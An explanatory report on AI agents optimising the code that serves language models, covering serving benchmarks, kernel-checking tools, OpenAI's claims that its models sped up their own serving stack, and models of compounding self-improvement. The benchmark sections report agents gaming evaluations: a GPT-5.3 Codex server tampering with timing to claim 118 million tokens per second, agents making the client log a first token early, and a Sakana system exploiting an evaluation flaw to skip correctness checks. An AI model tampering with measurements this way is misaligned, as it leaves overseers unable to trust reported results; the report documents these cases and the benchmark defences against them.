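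Kimi K3's server had a fault in the cache that lets requests share the beginning of a prompt. The cache could store a given prefix only once, so the server crashed when the same prefix came up again. A replay had revealed both this fault and a numerical error. The agent fixed the numerical error and tested one long prompt on a freshly started engine. That test passed, but a single request can't trigger a fault that requires a repeated prefix, however long the prompt is. The server crashed the same way in the final evaluation.

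Claude Opus 5.5 was more careful with its Gemma server. The agent had added code that pauses a request when memory runs short and later restores the request's cache. To test this code, it made the cache much smaller, so the server constantly had to pause and restore requests. Some outputs were invalid because the server was reading parts of the cache that it had never filled. The bug was older than the new code, but normal traffic had not exposed it.

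The agent changed how the server reads the cache, then filled the unused slots with NaN ("not a number"), a value that makes the results of most calculations using it invalid. Valid results would therefore show that the server no longer used those slots. The agent also compared the answers from paused requests with answers to the same requests run alone. Zhong and colleagues later confirmed that the server passed all three stress tests with the repair, after failing all three without it.

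In eight of the 11 failed runs, a symptom related to the failure had appeared during development. Some agents dismissed the symptom or did not investigate it, and in other runs a later edit brought back a fault that the agent had fixed. Agents also seldom tested whether the finished server could end its answers properly in realistic conditions. They checked this under load or with a long prompt in only five of the 33 cases.

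### When the speed measurement is wrong

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Other developers tried the kernels and found that some were slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company corrected its claims and made the evaluation stricter.

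A faulty timer or correctness check can mislead human engineers too, but an agent may try hundreds of versions, and the search keeps whichever scores best. If a flaw makes one version look 100 times as fast, the search will choose it over versions with smaller but real speedups.

In the more recent *InferenceBench*, an AI judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs for breaking the rules. GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens per second, with 6.4 nanoseconds per token. An A100 would need roughly a million times as long just to read the weights of a model that size. The benchmark's H100 is faster than an A100, but not by nearly that much. Judging by the run's code and logs, the agent had interfered with the measurement.

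The same server passed the accuracy test. It answered 122 of 500 multiple-choice questions correctly, just above the minimum of 121.6, which was 95% of the original model's score of 128. Random guessing among ten options would get about 50 right. The accuracy test doesn't protect against false speed claims, because a server that manipulates the timing can still answer the questions normally.

In two other runs, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2 separately found a way to make the client record the first token before the model had started processing the prompt, with the real answer following later. The measured wait was under 3 milliseconds, compared with about 840 milliseconds for a plain PyTorch server on these prompts. A benchmark can prevent this by timing only tokens the model produced. ServerBench, for example, compares the tokens the server reports with the text that reaches the client.

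Benchmarks also keep the scoring code out of the agent's reach. SEIS restores its protected files before it scores an engine, and runs the scorer in a separate process. ServerBench rebuilds the submitted server on a fresh machine and hides the details of its correctness tests from agents. After each run, a review agent and human reviewers examine the code and the agent's actions. They can disqualify a server that passed the automatic tests, or accept one that failed them but followed the rules.

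An AI judge can also make mistakes. The judge in *InferenceBench* was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the agents in the benchmark. A second judge, GPT-5.4, mostly agreed with it (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). People then checked 50 runs by hand and found that the judge had missed one violation but had not wrongly flagged any agent.

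An agent may also tune its code so closely to the workload it sees during development that the code gains little speed on anything else. *InferenceBench* and ServerBench therefore base the final score on held-out workloads, whose requests the agent never sees during development. This check fails if the held-out workloads have the same flaw as the visible one. In SEIS, they had the same fixed answer lengths that inflated speedups during development. The best engine ran 8.54 times as fast as the original on the held-out workloads, but only 3.27 times as fast on answers of natural length.

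### FpSan

FpSan (Floating-Point Sanitizer), part of OpenAI's Triton compiler, lets developers check many kernels without choosing a tolerance. The developer compiles the old and new kernels in a special mode, runs both on the same inputs and checks whether the results are identical.

In this mode, the compiler replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers and calculates with those. cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, a post by one of the tool's two developers, explains the method. For 32-bit numbers, FpSan scrambles the bits of each input to get a whole number between 0 and 2³² − 1. Results that are too large wrap around like the hours on a clock. Adding or multiplying these numbers gives the same result in any order.

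The sum from the beginning of this section shows the effect. FpSan turns 1 into 1 and 10⁸ into some whole number *P*. The two orders then give

$$(P + 1) - P = 1, \qquad (P - P) + 1 = 1.$$

A kernel that didn't add the 1 would return 0, and the developer would see the mistake immediately. Scrambling can also turn a tiny floating-point number into a very large whole number. An ordinary test may overlook a missing term that is smaller than its tolerance, but under FpSan the omission usually changes the result completely.

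FpSan's outputs are only useful for comparing two kernels, because its arithmetic no longer represents real quantities. For programs that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and the exponential function, and whose inputs don't affect which instructions run, cp4space proves that two algebraically equivalent versions will always agree. These programs include matrix multiplication and most of attention. The proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory.

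A correct rewrite of such a kernel can't fail the test, but a wrong one could pass if it gives the same results on the inputs tried. This guarantee doesn't cover some operations. According to Triton's documentation, *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, the tool does not preserve rules such as (√*x*)² = *x*, so a valid simplification that relies on one can look like an error. It also doesn't model rounding, infinities or NaN, and Triton recommends ordinary numerical tests for those. Quantisation needs such tests too, because it deliberately changes the numbers.

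OpenAI says it uses FpSan to help validate the kernels GPT-5.6 Sol writes. It does not say how many faulty kernels the tool has caught or how many faults reached production.

### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. In *LARK* (Constantinides and Cheng, 2026), agents write such proofs in the language Lean. An agent first divides a kernel into small segments, and Lean checks that the segments make up the whole. Agents then prove that each segment does the same as the corresponding PyTorch operation. People have to check the Lean definitions of the basic operations in advance, but they don't need to read every generated kernel.

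Constantinides and Cheng tried this on ten kernels from popular open-source serving frameworks. They verified nine and found a new bug in the tenth, a data race, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination. The result depends on which thread gets there first, so the kernel can pass a test many times and then fail.

LARK's proofs assume exact arithmetic, in which the two sums at the start of this section are equal. Such a proof would therefore accept a kernel that returns 0 where the original returns 1. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports kernels written by language models that pass ordinary tests and proofs about real numbers or integers but compute the wrong thing. Its system accounts for floating-point arithmetic and uses a separate tool, VerCors, to check for data races and invalid memory access. *ProofWright* (2025) had already used agents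 to write the annotations that VerCors needs.

A proof that a kernel is correct covers only that kernel, so an engineer who has proved every kernel correct still has to test the complete server. Such proofs would not have prevented the failures of Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 in ServerBench, which came from the code that admits requests and manages the cache.

The company doubleAI makes a much broader claim for its product Maxwell, which rewrites programs while they run. The product page, *Maxwell*, states that "every improvement is formally proven equivalent to the original code". It also advertises inference kernels that run 4.25 times as fast and a video model that needs 134 seconds for a clip instead of 250. These are the vendor's own claims, and the page doesn't explain how the proofs work or whether "equivalent" means identical to the last bit or equal in exact arithmetic. In a demonstration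 with the speech recognition model Whisper, doubleAI shows 180 transcriptions finishing in 50 seconds instead of 106, with identical text. That is a good test result for those 180 transcriptions, but a proof would have to cover every possible recording.

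## Models that have optimised their own serving code

OpenAI has reported twice that one of its models sped up the code that serves it, first GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and then GPT-5.6 Sol in July. People directed the work in both cases. The changes went into servers that handle real traffic, so in one way they matter more than a benchmark score, but OpenAI has not published the code or the measurements behind its figures.

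### GPT-5.5 and uneven requests

A GPU divides each operation among many cores, and the operation finishes only when the slowest core does. This causes delays when one user has a long conversation and another a short one. Suppose eight cores have to read the KV caches of two conversations, one with 70,000 tokens and one with 10,000. If the engine always splits a conversation into four chunks, four cores read 17,500 tokens each, while the other four read 2,500 each and then wait. Splitting the long conversation into seven chunks and leaving the short one whole would give every core 10,000 tokens, and the operation would take 43% less time.

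Before GPT-5.5, OpenAI divided the serving work into a fixed number of chunks. Codex then analysed weeks of production traffic and wrote rules for dividing the work more evenly, which OpenAI says increased token generation speeds by over 20%. OpenAI announced this on the day it released GPT-5.5, so presumably much of the traffic came from users of earlier models. Codex is the scaffold, but OpenAI presents the new rules as an example of how GPT-5.5 improved its own infrastructure.

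OpenAI's engineers had set the goal of serving GPT-5.5 with the same delay per token as GPT-5.4, although more capable models are often slower. Codex sketched possible approaches, set up experiments and helped the engineers decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI does not say who noticed that the fixed chunks were a problem, or who reviewed the new rules and put them into production. If Codex found the problem in the traffic data, it did something harder than solve a well-defined problem given to it by an engineer.

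Outsiders can't confirm the 20% by timing GPT-5.5. They could check that it was about as fast as GPT-5.4, but that speed results from a new model, the NVIDIA systems OpenAI designed it for, and all the software changes combined.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol changed

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol covers much more of the serving stack.

| Part of the stack | What GPT-5.6 Sol did | Gain reported by OpenAI |
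|---|---|---|
| Routing and load balancing | Analysed traffic, found overlooked imbalances, tested new strategies and tuned the rules | Much lower costs, no figure |
| Forward pass and kernels | Found work to precompute, skip or run in parallel, and rewrote production kernels | Serving costs down 20% |
| Engine configuration | Generated and tested settings for different workloads | No figure |
| Draft model | Ran hundreds of experiments on its design and supervised its training | Token-generation efficiency up more than 15% |

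OpenAI routes each request in several steps. It first chooses a location with free capacity and a suitable type of chip. Within a cluster, it then picks a copy of the model, taking into account each copy's load, the length of the request and what is already in the cache. Finally, it divides the work within that copy among chips, the model's sub-networks and computing cores. GPT-5.5's rules applied roughly at this last step. The vLLM router described earlier uses only the number of waiting and running requests. OpenAI's rules use more inputs, so there is more to tune, and the best values can shift as traffic changes.

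In the forward pass, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for computation that the engine could do in advance or avoid. OpenAI gives no examples, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose a layer multiplies each token's numbers *x* by a fixed list of scaling factors *g*, and then by a weight matrix *W*. Because

$$(x \odot g)\,W = x\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W\big),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, the engine can combine *g* and *W* once, when it loads the model, and save a step for every token afterwards. In exact arithmetic, the answer is the same.

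The model then rewrote production kernels in Triton and Gluon, two languages that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in both, and says this is partly why the work succeeded. The company also controls the compiler and the FpSan checker, so it can adapt the model, the language and the tests to one another. The same agent may get worse results in an unfamiliar kernel language.

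GPT-5.6 Sol tested the engine's configuration settings, such as the batch size, how to split the model across chips and how to manage the KV cache. OpenAI says its engineers previously relied on general rules because there were too many combinations to tune systematically. Six settings with ten possible values each make a million combinations, which would take almost two years to test at one minute each. The best combination also depends on the workload.

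A language model may not be the best tool for choosing serving settings. In *InferenceBench*, a conventional search program chose vLLM settings better than every agent did. OpenAI does not say whether it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with such a program, a comparison that would show how much the agent adds. Production traffic is more complicated than the benchmark's, and an agent that can read it may find better settings to test.

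### The draft model

GPT-5.6 Sol's work went beyond inference code to the draft model, whose size, structure and input features it varied. During training, it intervened on its own when hardware failed or a run became unstable.

A larger draft model usually guesses more accurately but takes longer to produce each guess, so the best size is hard to predict without experiments. A modest improvement in accuracy could produce the gain OpenAI reports, if the new draft model is as fast as the old one. In the simple model of speculative decoding used earlier, with four proposed tokens, raising the share that the main model accepts from 60% to 68% gives 15% more tokens per forward pass.

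Hundreds of experiments are a lot for people to set up and monitor, so an agent that does this work could be useful even if none of its ideas were new. But OpenAI doesn't say how many experiments failed or what they cost. The cost of the GPUs that GPT-5.6 Sol used to find and train a better draft model offsets part of the saving from that model.

### Twenty per cent and fifteen per cent

OpenAI's two figures measure different things. Cutting serving costs by 20% means the same money buys 25% more output. OpenAI doesn't define "token-generation efficiency", which could mean tokens per second, per forward pass or per hour of GPU time.

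It is also unclear whether the two gains add to each other. OpenAI's July engineering post attributes the 20% to the forward pass and the kernels. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), published a day later, says the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost by 20%, so other work, perhaps including the draft model, may have contributed too.

Suppose the gains are separate and the 15% refers to output per hour of GPU time. Better drafting speeds up decode but not prefill. If decode accounts for 60% of the cost that remains after the kernel work, the new cost is

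$$0.8 \times \left(0.4 + \frac{0.6}{1.15}\right) \approx 0.74$$

of the original, a total saving of 26%. If the 20% already includes the better draft model, the total is still 20%.

OpenAI's price cuts of 30 July don't resolve this. The company presented them as passing the gains on to customers. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but left the standard price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. A 20% reduction in cost can't by itself account for an 80% reduction in price, so Luna's price must also reflect other savings or a smaller profit margin.

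The faster versions are a little more informative. In April, GPT-5.5's Fast mode in Codex ran at 1.5 times the standard speed for 2.5 times the price. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's Fast mode ran at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. More efficient code could explain the improvement, but so could spare capacity or a decision to charge less. Hardware can also change the speed. OpenAI runs its even faster Ultrafast mode on Cerebras chips (*Previewing Ultrafast*).

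### What OpenAI means by "autonomously"

On 29 July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels". The next day it repeated the claim but began it with "Within a human-led process". The two descriptions are compatible. For example, an engineer might choose a slow kernel, leave GPT-5.6 Sol to work on it alone for a day and then review the result. The model would write the kernel autonomously, while the engineer would choose the work and approve it.

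OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol speeds up every part of its team's work, but does not say who selected the kernels, how many people reviewed each one, or whether the model could release anything by itself.

In its Ultrafast announcement, OpenAI comes closest to answering the last question when it says that "engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment". That sentence describes how OpenAI's engineers use the faster GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may not apply to the kernel work. Still, it fits what OpenAI said in September about its "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

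Most likely, people at OpenAI chose the goals and controlled releases, and the model did much of the work in between. OpenAI has published nothing that shows either model deploying a change to its own inference code without approval.

### Similar claims about different code

Several other reports that sound like self-optimisation concern code other than the model's own serving code. AlphaEvolve, for example, used Gemini models to speed up a kernel for training Gemini.

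An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs before they can merge, according to an Anthropic passage quoted on the link blog skybrian. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is relevant to serving because it concerns checking production code as well as writing it, but the passage covers Anthropic's code in general and gives no figure for how much faster Claude made its own inference engine.

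Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max worked on an attention kernel in a long optimisation test. All the models in the test worked on the same Triton kernel, and none worked on the software that served it, according to a Hacker News commenter replying to a reader who thought each model had sped up its own code. The test therefore compares how well models optimise a kernel. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the kernel 3.3 times as fast, and some models stopped early after five rounds in a row without using a tool.

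*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September, does not provide a third case, because it does not claim that Astra optimised its own serving code. OpenAI reports that Astra completes computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but credits that to a more efficient model and an improved Codex scaffold. OpenAI does not seem to have claimed this kind of self-optimisation for GPT-6.1 Sol either. The newer models may still have helped optimise their serving code, since Costa and colleagues found that Astra writes faster kernels than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would give OpenAI good reason to use it.

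### DeepSeek-R1 and llama.cpp

The best-documented case is much smaller and dates from January 2025. llama.cpp is an open-source inference engine that can also run in a web browser, using the WebAssembly code format. The developer Xuan-Son Nguyen (ngxson) submitted a patch to double its speed there. Willison (2025), in *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD*, quotes Nguyen as saying that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 99% of the code, while Nguyen developed the tests and wrote the prompts.

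The patch speeds up dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. A matrix multiplication consists of many dot products. Simple code handles one pair at a time, but modern processors have SIMD instructions that handle several at once. In WebAssembly, one such instruction can work on sixteen 8-bit numbers. llama.cpp stores quantised weights in many formats, and each needs its own code to unpack the numbers and multiply them.

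The work, which Nguyen describes in *convert ARM NEON to WASM SIMD prompt*, took one Sunday. For the simpler formats, R1 translated existing code for ARM processors correctly on the first attempt. For the more complicated ones, Nguyen asked it to write new code and usually had to prompt it four to eight more times. The code for one 6-bit format did not work until Nguyen told R1 to optimise a single part and leave the rest alone. R1 took three to five minutes per answer, and Nguyen copied the code between the chat window and the project, which a coding agent would now do itself.

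Other people improved the patch before the project accepted it. The record of the change, *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD*, lists a second contributor, camel-cdr, as co-author of a better version of one function. Camel-cdr also helped fix a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. It isn't clear whether R1 or a person wrote the faulty line.

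R1 did not speed itself up. Nguyen used it through DeepSeek's website, so it ran on DeepSeek's servers and not on llama.cpp, and the full model is far too large for a browser. At most, the patch helped people who run small models derived from R1 on their own machines. The patch belongs with the experiments in which a model optimises another model's inference code.

Nguyen's claim is nevertheless easier to check than OpenAI's. The code and many of the prompts are public, and anyone can compile the old and new versions and time them. Willison repeats the claim of doubled speed but gives no timings of his own.

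### How much the claims prove

No one has published an independent confirmation of OpenAI's figures. Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* repeats both the 20% and the 15%, but OpenAI supplied its information on inference in writing, and the three OpenAI employees interviewed for it are three of the five people who wrote OpenAI's own post. The article is mainly useful for listing other improvements. OpenAI moved traffic away from older CPUs, which shortened the time to first token by 20%, and began sending only the new part of each conversation, which made complete tasks about 40% faster. A customer who noticed that Codex had become faster therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels.

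The missing baseline is a larger problem. A Hacker News commenter points out that a company could release a model without the basic optimisations, have it speed itself up 20 times and then call it superior. OpenAI is unlikely to have done this, since it serves a billion users and wasted computation costs it money. But a new model may need new kernels, and the first version of a kernel is often slow, so part of the 20% could be a saving over code that nobody had tuned.

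A reported speedup can depend heavily on the baseline. The University of Washington's *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (2026) reports a speedup of 5.95× over vLLM for its code-editing engine. When Kamahori and colleagues compared their engine with a version of vLLM that used a draft model, the speedup was 2.0×. Changes to the engine may account for some of the difference, but vLLM is a much stronger baseline when it also uses speculative decoding.

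In *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, Together AI reports that its agents' code produced 2,118 tokens per second with Llama 3.2 1B on a B200, compared with 1,649 for its hand-written megakernel. This is a vendor's claim, but Together AI names the model, the GPU and the competing code, so another team could try to reproduce the result.

The size of OpenAI's saving is plausible, though rather high. In *Agentic kernels in production*, the inference company Baseten reports that kernels written by its agents increased the output of MiniMax M3, a language model, by 5.5%. Its agents' kernels also reduced the waiting time for two image models, Qwen-Image by 42.3% and FLUX.2 by 15.2%. The kernels that CAKE's agents wrote with GPT-5.6 Sol increased a server's throughput by up to 7.6%. OpenAI's 20% saving corresponds to 25% more output for the same money, which is more than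 three times either language-model gain. But OpenAI's figure covers changes throughout the forward pass, while CAKE's result came from a single family of kernels.

OpenAI also describes only the optimisations that worked. It doesn't mention any kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to improve, or any changes that engineers had to reverse after release. Even if the reported gains are accurate, nobody outside the company can work out how often the model succeeds, which a company would need to know before letting a model work with less supervision.

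How much of OpenAI's gain came from the model is hardest to determine. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol wrote every line of a kernel, an engineer may have supplied the main idea, as Sul and Ré did for their agent-written megakernel. A model may also have found an idea that an engineer then implemented. The share of code a model wrote therefore doesn't show what the engineers would have achieved without it.

### Evidence that would settle it

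OpenAI could resolve the question of the two percentages with a fairly simple test. It would replay the same recorded traffic on the same GPUs, with the same limits on waiting time, using four versions of the software:

| | Old draft model | New draft model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old kernels** | Baseline | Effect of the draft model |
| **New kernels** | Effect of the kernels | Combined effect |

The company would have to report the cost per token in each case and state when its engineers last tuned the old kernels. It should also report the model's accuracy with each version.

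If OpenAI published a few pairs of old and new kernels, others could check part of the result. Triton and Gluon are open source, so anyone with the right GPU could run the kernels. OpenAI may not want to publish them because kernels can reveal the dimensions and structure of its models. An outside auditor could instead run the comparison at OpenAI and publish only the timings.

To establish how much the model contributed, the auditor would also need records of who proposed, wrote and approved each change, how many attempts failed, and which changes engineers later reversed. The records should also include the cost of running the agent. A kernel that saves $10,000 a month is a good investment if the search cost $500, but not if it cost $500,000 and OpenAI replaces the model after a year.

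Even complete records can't show what would have happened without the model, but an experiment could. OpenAI could take 40 kernels that need work and randomly assign half to engineers who use GPT-5.6 Sol and half to engineers who don't. Both groups would get the same number of hours, and the company would compare the speedups. With only 20 kernels in each group, a few unusually slow ones could distort the averages, so it would help to pair similar kernels first and randomly split each pair between the groups. The kernels optimised without the model would stay slower for a few weeks, but OpenAI could give them to GPT-5.6 Sol afterwards.

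## How much speed is left and whether gains compound

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol cut the company's serving costs by 20%. Whether a model can keep making such cuts depends on how far the code is from the hardware's limits and on whether each gain helps the model find the next one. The hardware limit is easy to calculate for a single user, but researchers disagree about whether the gains compound.

### The bandwidth limit

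To decode for a single user, a GPU has to read all of an ordinary model's weights in every forward pass. Its memory bandwidth therefore limits its speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per pass}} \times \text{tokens accepted per pass}.$$

The last factor is 1 without speculative decoding. With it, the factor also counts the extra token that the main model adds.

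Qwen3-0.6B, the model in SEIS, has about 1.2 GB of weights at 16 bits. The SXM version of the H100 reads up to 3.35 TB per second, so a pass takes at least 0.36 milliseconds, which limits speed to about 2,800 tokens per second. The table compares such limits with the speeds Xu and colleagues measured on maths questions.

| Engine | Weights read per pass | Tokens per pass | Limit, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Share of limit |
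|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 1.2 GB | 1 | 2,800 | 594 | 21% |
| Best engine, 8-bit, no speculation | 0.6 GB | 1 | 5,600 | 1,831 | 33% |
| Best engine, 8-bit, with speculation | 0.6 GB | 1.94 | 10,800 | 1,942 | 18% |

These shares are approximate. Xu and colleagues don't say which version of the H100 they used, and the limits would be 40% lower on the PCIe version. The measured speeds include prefill, so decoding alone was somewhat closer to the limit. The 1.94 tokens per pass comes from a simulation on other texts, and the real engine used speculation only when it predicted a time saving.

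The agents raised the limit on the engine's speed and also got closer to it. Storing the weights in 8 bits doubled the limit. Speculative decoding almost doubled it again, but the engine became only 6% faster, partly because a checking pass takes longer than an ordinary one. The agents also tried an 8-bit floating-point format, which was no faster than 8-bit integers, and checking 32 positions at once, which was slower than checking eight or sixteen.

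Even without speculation, the best engine reached only a third of its limit, because kernels also need time to start, wait for earlier results and finish. These delays matter more in such a small model, where each kernel has little to read. In Xu and colleagues' profile, this version made 145 kernel calls per token, with a combined running time of 775 microseconds, or about 5 microseconds per call. An average call reads only 4 MB of weights, which takes 1.2 microseconds at full bandwidth. The 5 microseconds is a rough figure, because the profile counts overlapping kernels separately and includes prefill.

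A larger model loses a smaller share of its time to this delay. The original Qwen3-0.6B engine took 1.68 milliseconds per token, about 1.3 milliseconds more than the minimum needed to read the weights. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 4.8 milliseconds to read its 16 GB of weights. If it also lost 1.3 milliseconds per token, it would run at 78% of its maximum speed. Removing the delay would make it 1.28 times as fast, compared with 4.7 times for Qwen3-0.6B. This is a good reason not to expect SEIS's speedups on a large model.

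The limit also depends on the workload, because the GPU has to read the KV cache too. The next table uses the cache size from the section on memory, about 115 kB per token.

| Load on Qwen3-0.6B | Limit with 16-bit weights | Limit with 8-bit weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, very short text | 2,800 tokens/s | 5,600 tokens/s | 100% |
| One request, 32,768 tokens of context | 680 tokens/s | 770 tokens/s | 14% |
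| 64 requests, 1,000 tokens of context each | 25,100 tokens/s | 27,000 tokens/s | 8% |

With 64 requests, the caches take up six times as much memory as the 16-bit weights, so shrinking the weights hardly helps. Halving the caches would raise the limit by 75%. A busy commercial server is more like the last row than the first, and with enough requests its compute units become the bottleneck. An outsider can't calculate how much faster OpenAI's models could run without knowing their dimensions and OpenAI's traffic.

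### Inferring a kernel's share of the time

A kernel can run far below its limit and still be a poor target if it takes up little of the total time. Amdahl's law, introduced earlier, also works backwards. If one part of a program becomes *s* times as fast and the whole program *S* times as fast, the part took up this share of the original time:

$$p = \frac{1-1/S}{1-1/s}.$$

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up one kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Before the speedup, the kernel took up 5.3% of training time if "23%" means it then ran at 1.23 times its old speed, or 4.3% if it means the kernel took 23% less time. Alexander Novikov of Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that the team had improved the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, which could mean the latter.

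Rounding matters more than this difference in wording. A saving reported as 1% could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the kernel's share could be between about 2% and 8%.

If this kernel took 5.3% of training time, even an infinitely fast version would have reduced training time by only 5.3%. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8% rather than 1%, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of the time. Returns therefore diminish even if the agent finds equally large speedups every time. To keep saving 1%, it has to move to other parts of the program.

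AlphaEvolve may help with that too. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve shortened kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. This could matter more for long-term progress than the 1%, since engineers can start on the next kernel sooner.

### A model of the feedback

OpenAI writes that improvements at every layer of its serving stack "compound". In the simplest sense, this means they multiply. If changes to routing, kernels and the draft model each cut the remaining cost by 10%, the new cost is 0.9³, or about 73%, of the original. The result would be the same if people, rather than AI agents, had made all three changes.

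Feedback is a stronger kind of compounding, in which one improvement makes the next one come sooner or makes it larger. Faster inference can make the next improvement come sooner. Suppose a round of optimisation takes ten weeks, with five spent generating tokens and five on compiling, testing and human review. If that round makes generation 1.25 times as fast, the next round takes 4 + 5 = 9 weeks, so the whole round is only 1.11 times as fast.

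Even instant generation would leave five weeks of other work, so faster generation alone could make rounds at most twice as fast. Human review would not speed up, but some of the testing would, because a model that optimises its own engine runs its speed tests on that engine.

How much the engine improves in total depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Speedups multiply, so their logarithms add up. If the first round makes the engine *S*₁ times as fast, and each later round's logarithmic gain is *r* times the previous one, the total speedup approaches

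$$S_{\text{total}} = S_1^{\,1+r+r^2+\cdots} = S_1^{\,1/(1-r)}.$$

With a first gain of 1.2× and *r* = 0.5, the next rounds bring 1.095× and 1.047×, and the total never exceeds 1.44×.

| Each logarithmic gain relative to the last (*r*) | Total speedup after a first gain of 1.2× |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44× |
| 0.8 | 2.49× |
| 0.9 | 6.19× |
| 1 | No limit |

In this model, faster rounds make the gains arrive sooner but don't make them larger. With *r* = 0.5, four rounds make the engine 1.41 times as fast. They take 40 weeks without feedback, or 36.6 weeks if generation takes up half of the first round and speeds up after each round. Either way, the total speedup can't exceed 1.44×.

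Real progress is less regular. The chain that produced the best SEIS engine reached 1.73 times the original speed in its first session. The next sixteen sessions raised that to 3.19×, an average gain of about 4% each. When the chain then adopted speculative decoding, the speed fell to 2.37× because the new code was unfinished, but by session 20 it had reached 6.28×. A new technique can evidently restart progress after gains have become small, although the benefit here was smaller in reality than in the development tests. None of this progress came from feedback, because Claude did not run on this engine.

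Gains could continue for much longer if something, such as new hardware, keeps making room for improvement. A GPU with twice the memory bandwidth doubles the decode limit and usually needs new kernels for agents to optimise. AI systems can also help improve the hardware. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in the design of an upcoming chip. But designing and manufacturing a chip takes far longer than rewriting a kernel.

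New model architectures also change how fast inference can run. A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token, and a model that keeps a running state needs less cache for a long text. Either change usually requires training a new model, so the speedup doesn't come from inference code alone.

A better optimiser could raise *r* by finding ideas that earlier models missed. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Claude Opus 5 at building servers in ServerBench. That improvement came with a new model, whereas faster inference code doesn't change a model's abilities. The feedback is therefore much stronger if developers can use faster inference to build more capable models.

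### What cheaper inference can buy

Cheaper inference produces the same answers for less money. Developers can spend the savings on more attempts, which partly substitutes for a more capable model. Suppose a model solves a kernel problem 20% of the time and a test reliably identifies correct solutions. Four independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A 20% cut in the cost per attempt pays for a fifth, which raises this to 67%. But extra attempts don't help if the model can't solve the problem at all. They also help less in practice than in this example, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

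Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, provide a rough exchange rate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, the amount of useful research work that AI systems do is proportional to

$$K \times e^{\gamma\,\text{ECI}},$$

where *K* is the amount of inference compute and γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3. One extra ECI point is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more compute.

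A 20% cost cut gives 25% more output for the same money, which is worth 0.7 to 1.5 ECI points at this exchange rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. So if OpenAI achieves its reported saving on the inference it uses for research, the saving could be worth about as much to its AI-assisted research as a minor model release. The estimate of γ is weak, though. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models.

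Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of AI work, because it needs people and computing power for experiments too. An agent that writes code faster may have to wait longer for a free GPU. By one estimate the paper cites, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

The model accounts for this by weighting each input by its share of R&D spending, which is reasonable if companies spend efficiently. If inference makes up 10% of spending, 25% more inference multiplies total research effort by 1.25<sup>0.1</sup>, an increase of about 2%. If inference makes up half, the increase is about 12%. Companies have published almost nothing about the real share. It is probably growing fast, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

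Savings can also go towards training a better model. Faster inference code can shorten reinforcement learning directly, because in this part of training the model practises on tasks by generating huge numbers of answers and learns from the results.

Better training can also cut costs by letting a small model replace a larger one. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Terra matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. A speed test of the inference code would not show how much of that saving came from training.

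### Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6's part in the recent improvements makes it optimistic about how the pace of optimisation "will accelerate", but it doesn't forecast how much faster its models will become. The company could be right about the pace even if the total gain is limited. A team that used to make five changes a month might make twenty, but if each saves a tenth as much, its costs fall more slowly than before.

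Cunningham and colleagues ask a broader question, which is whether AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

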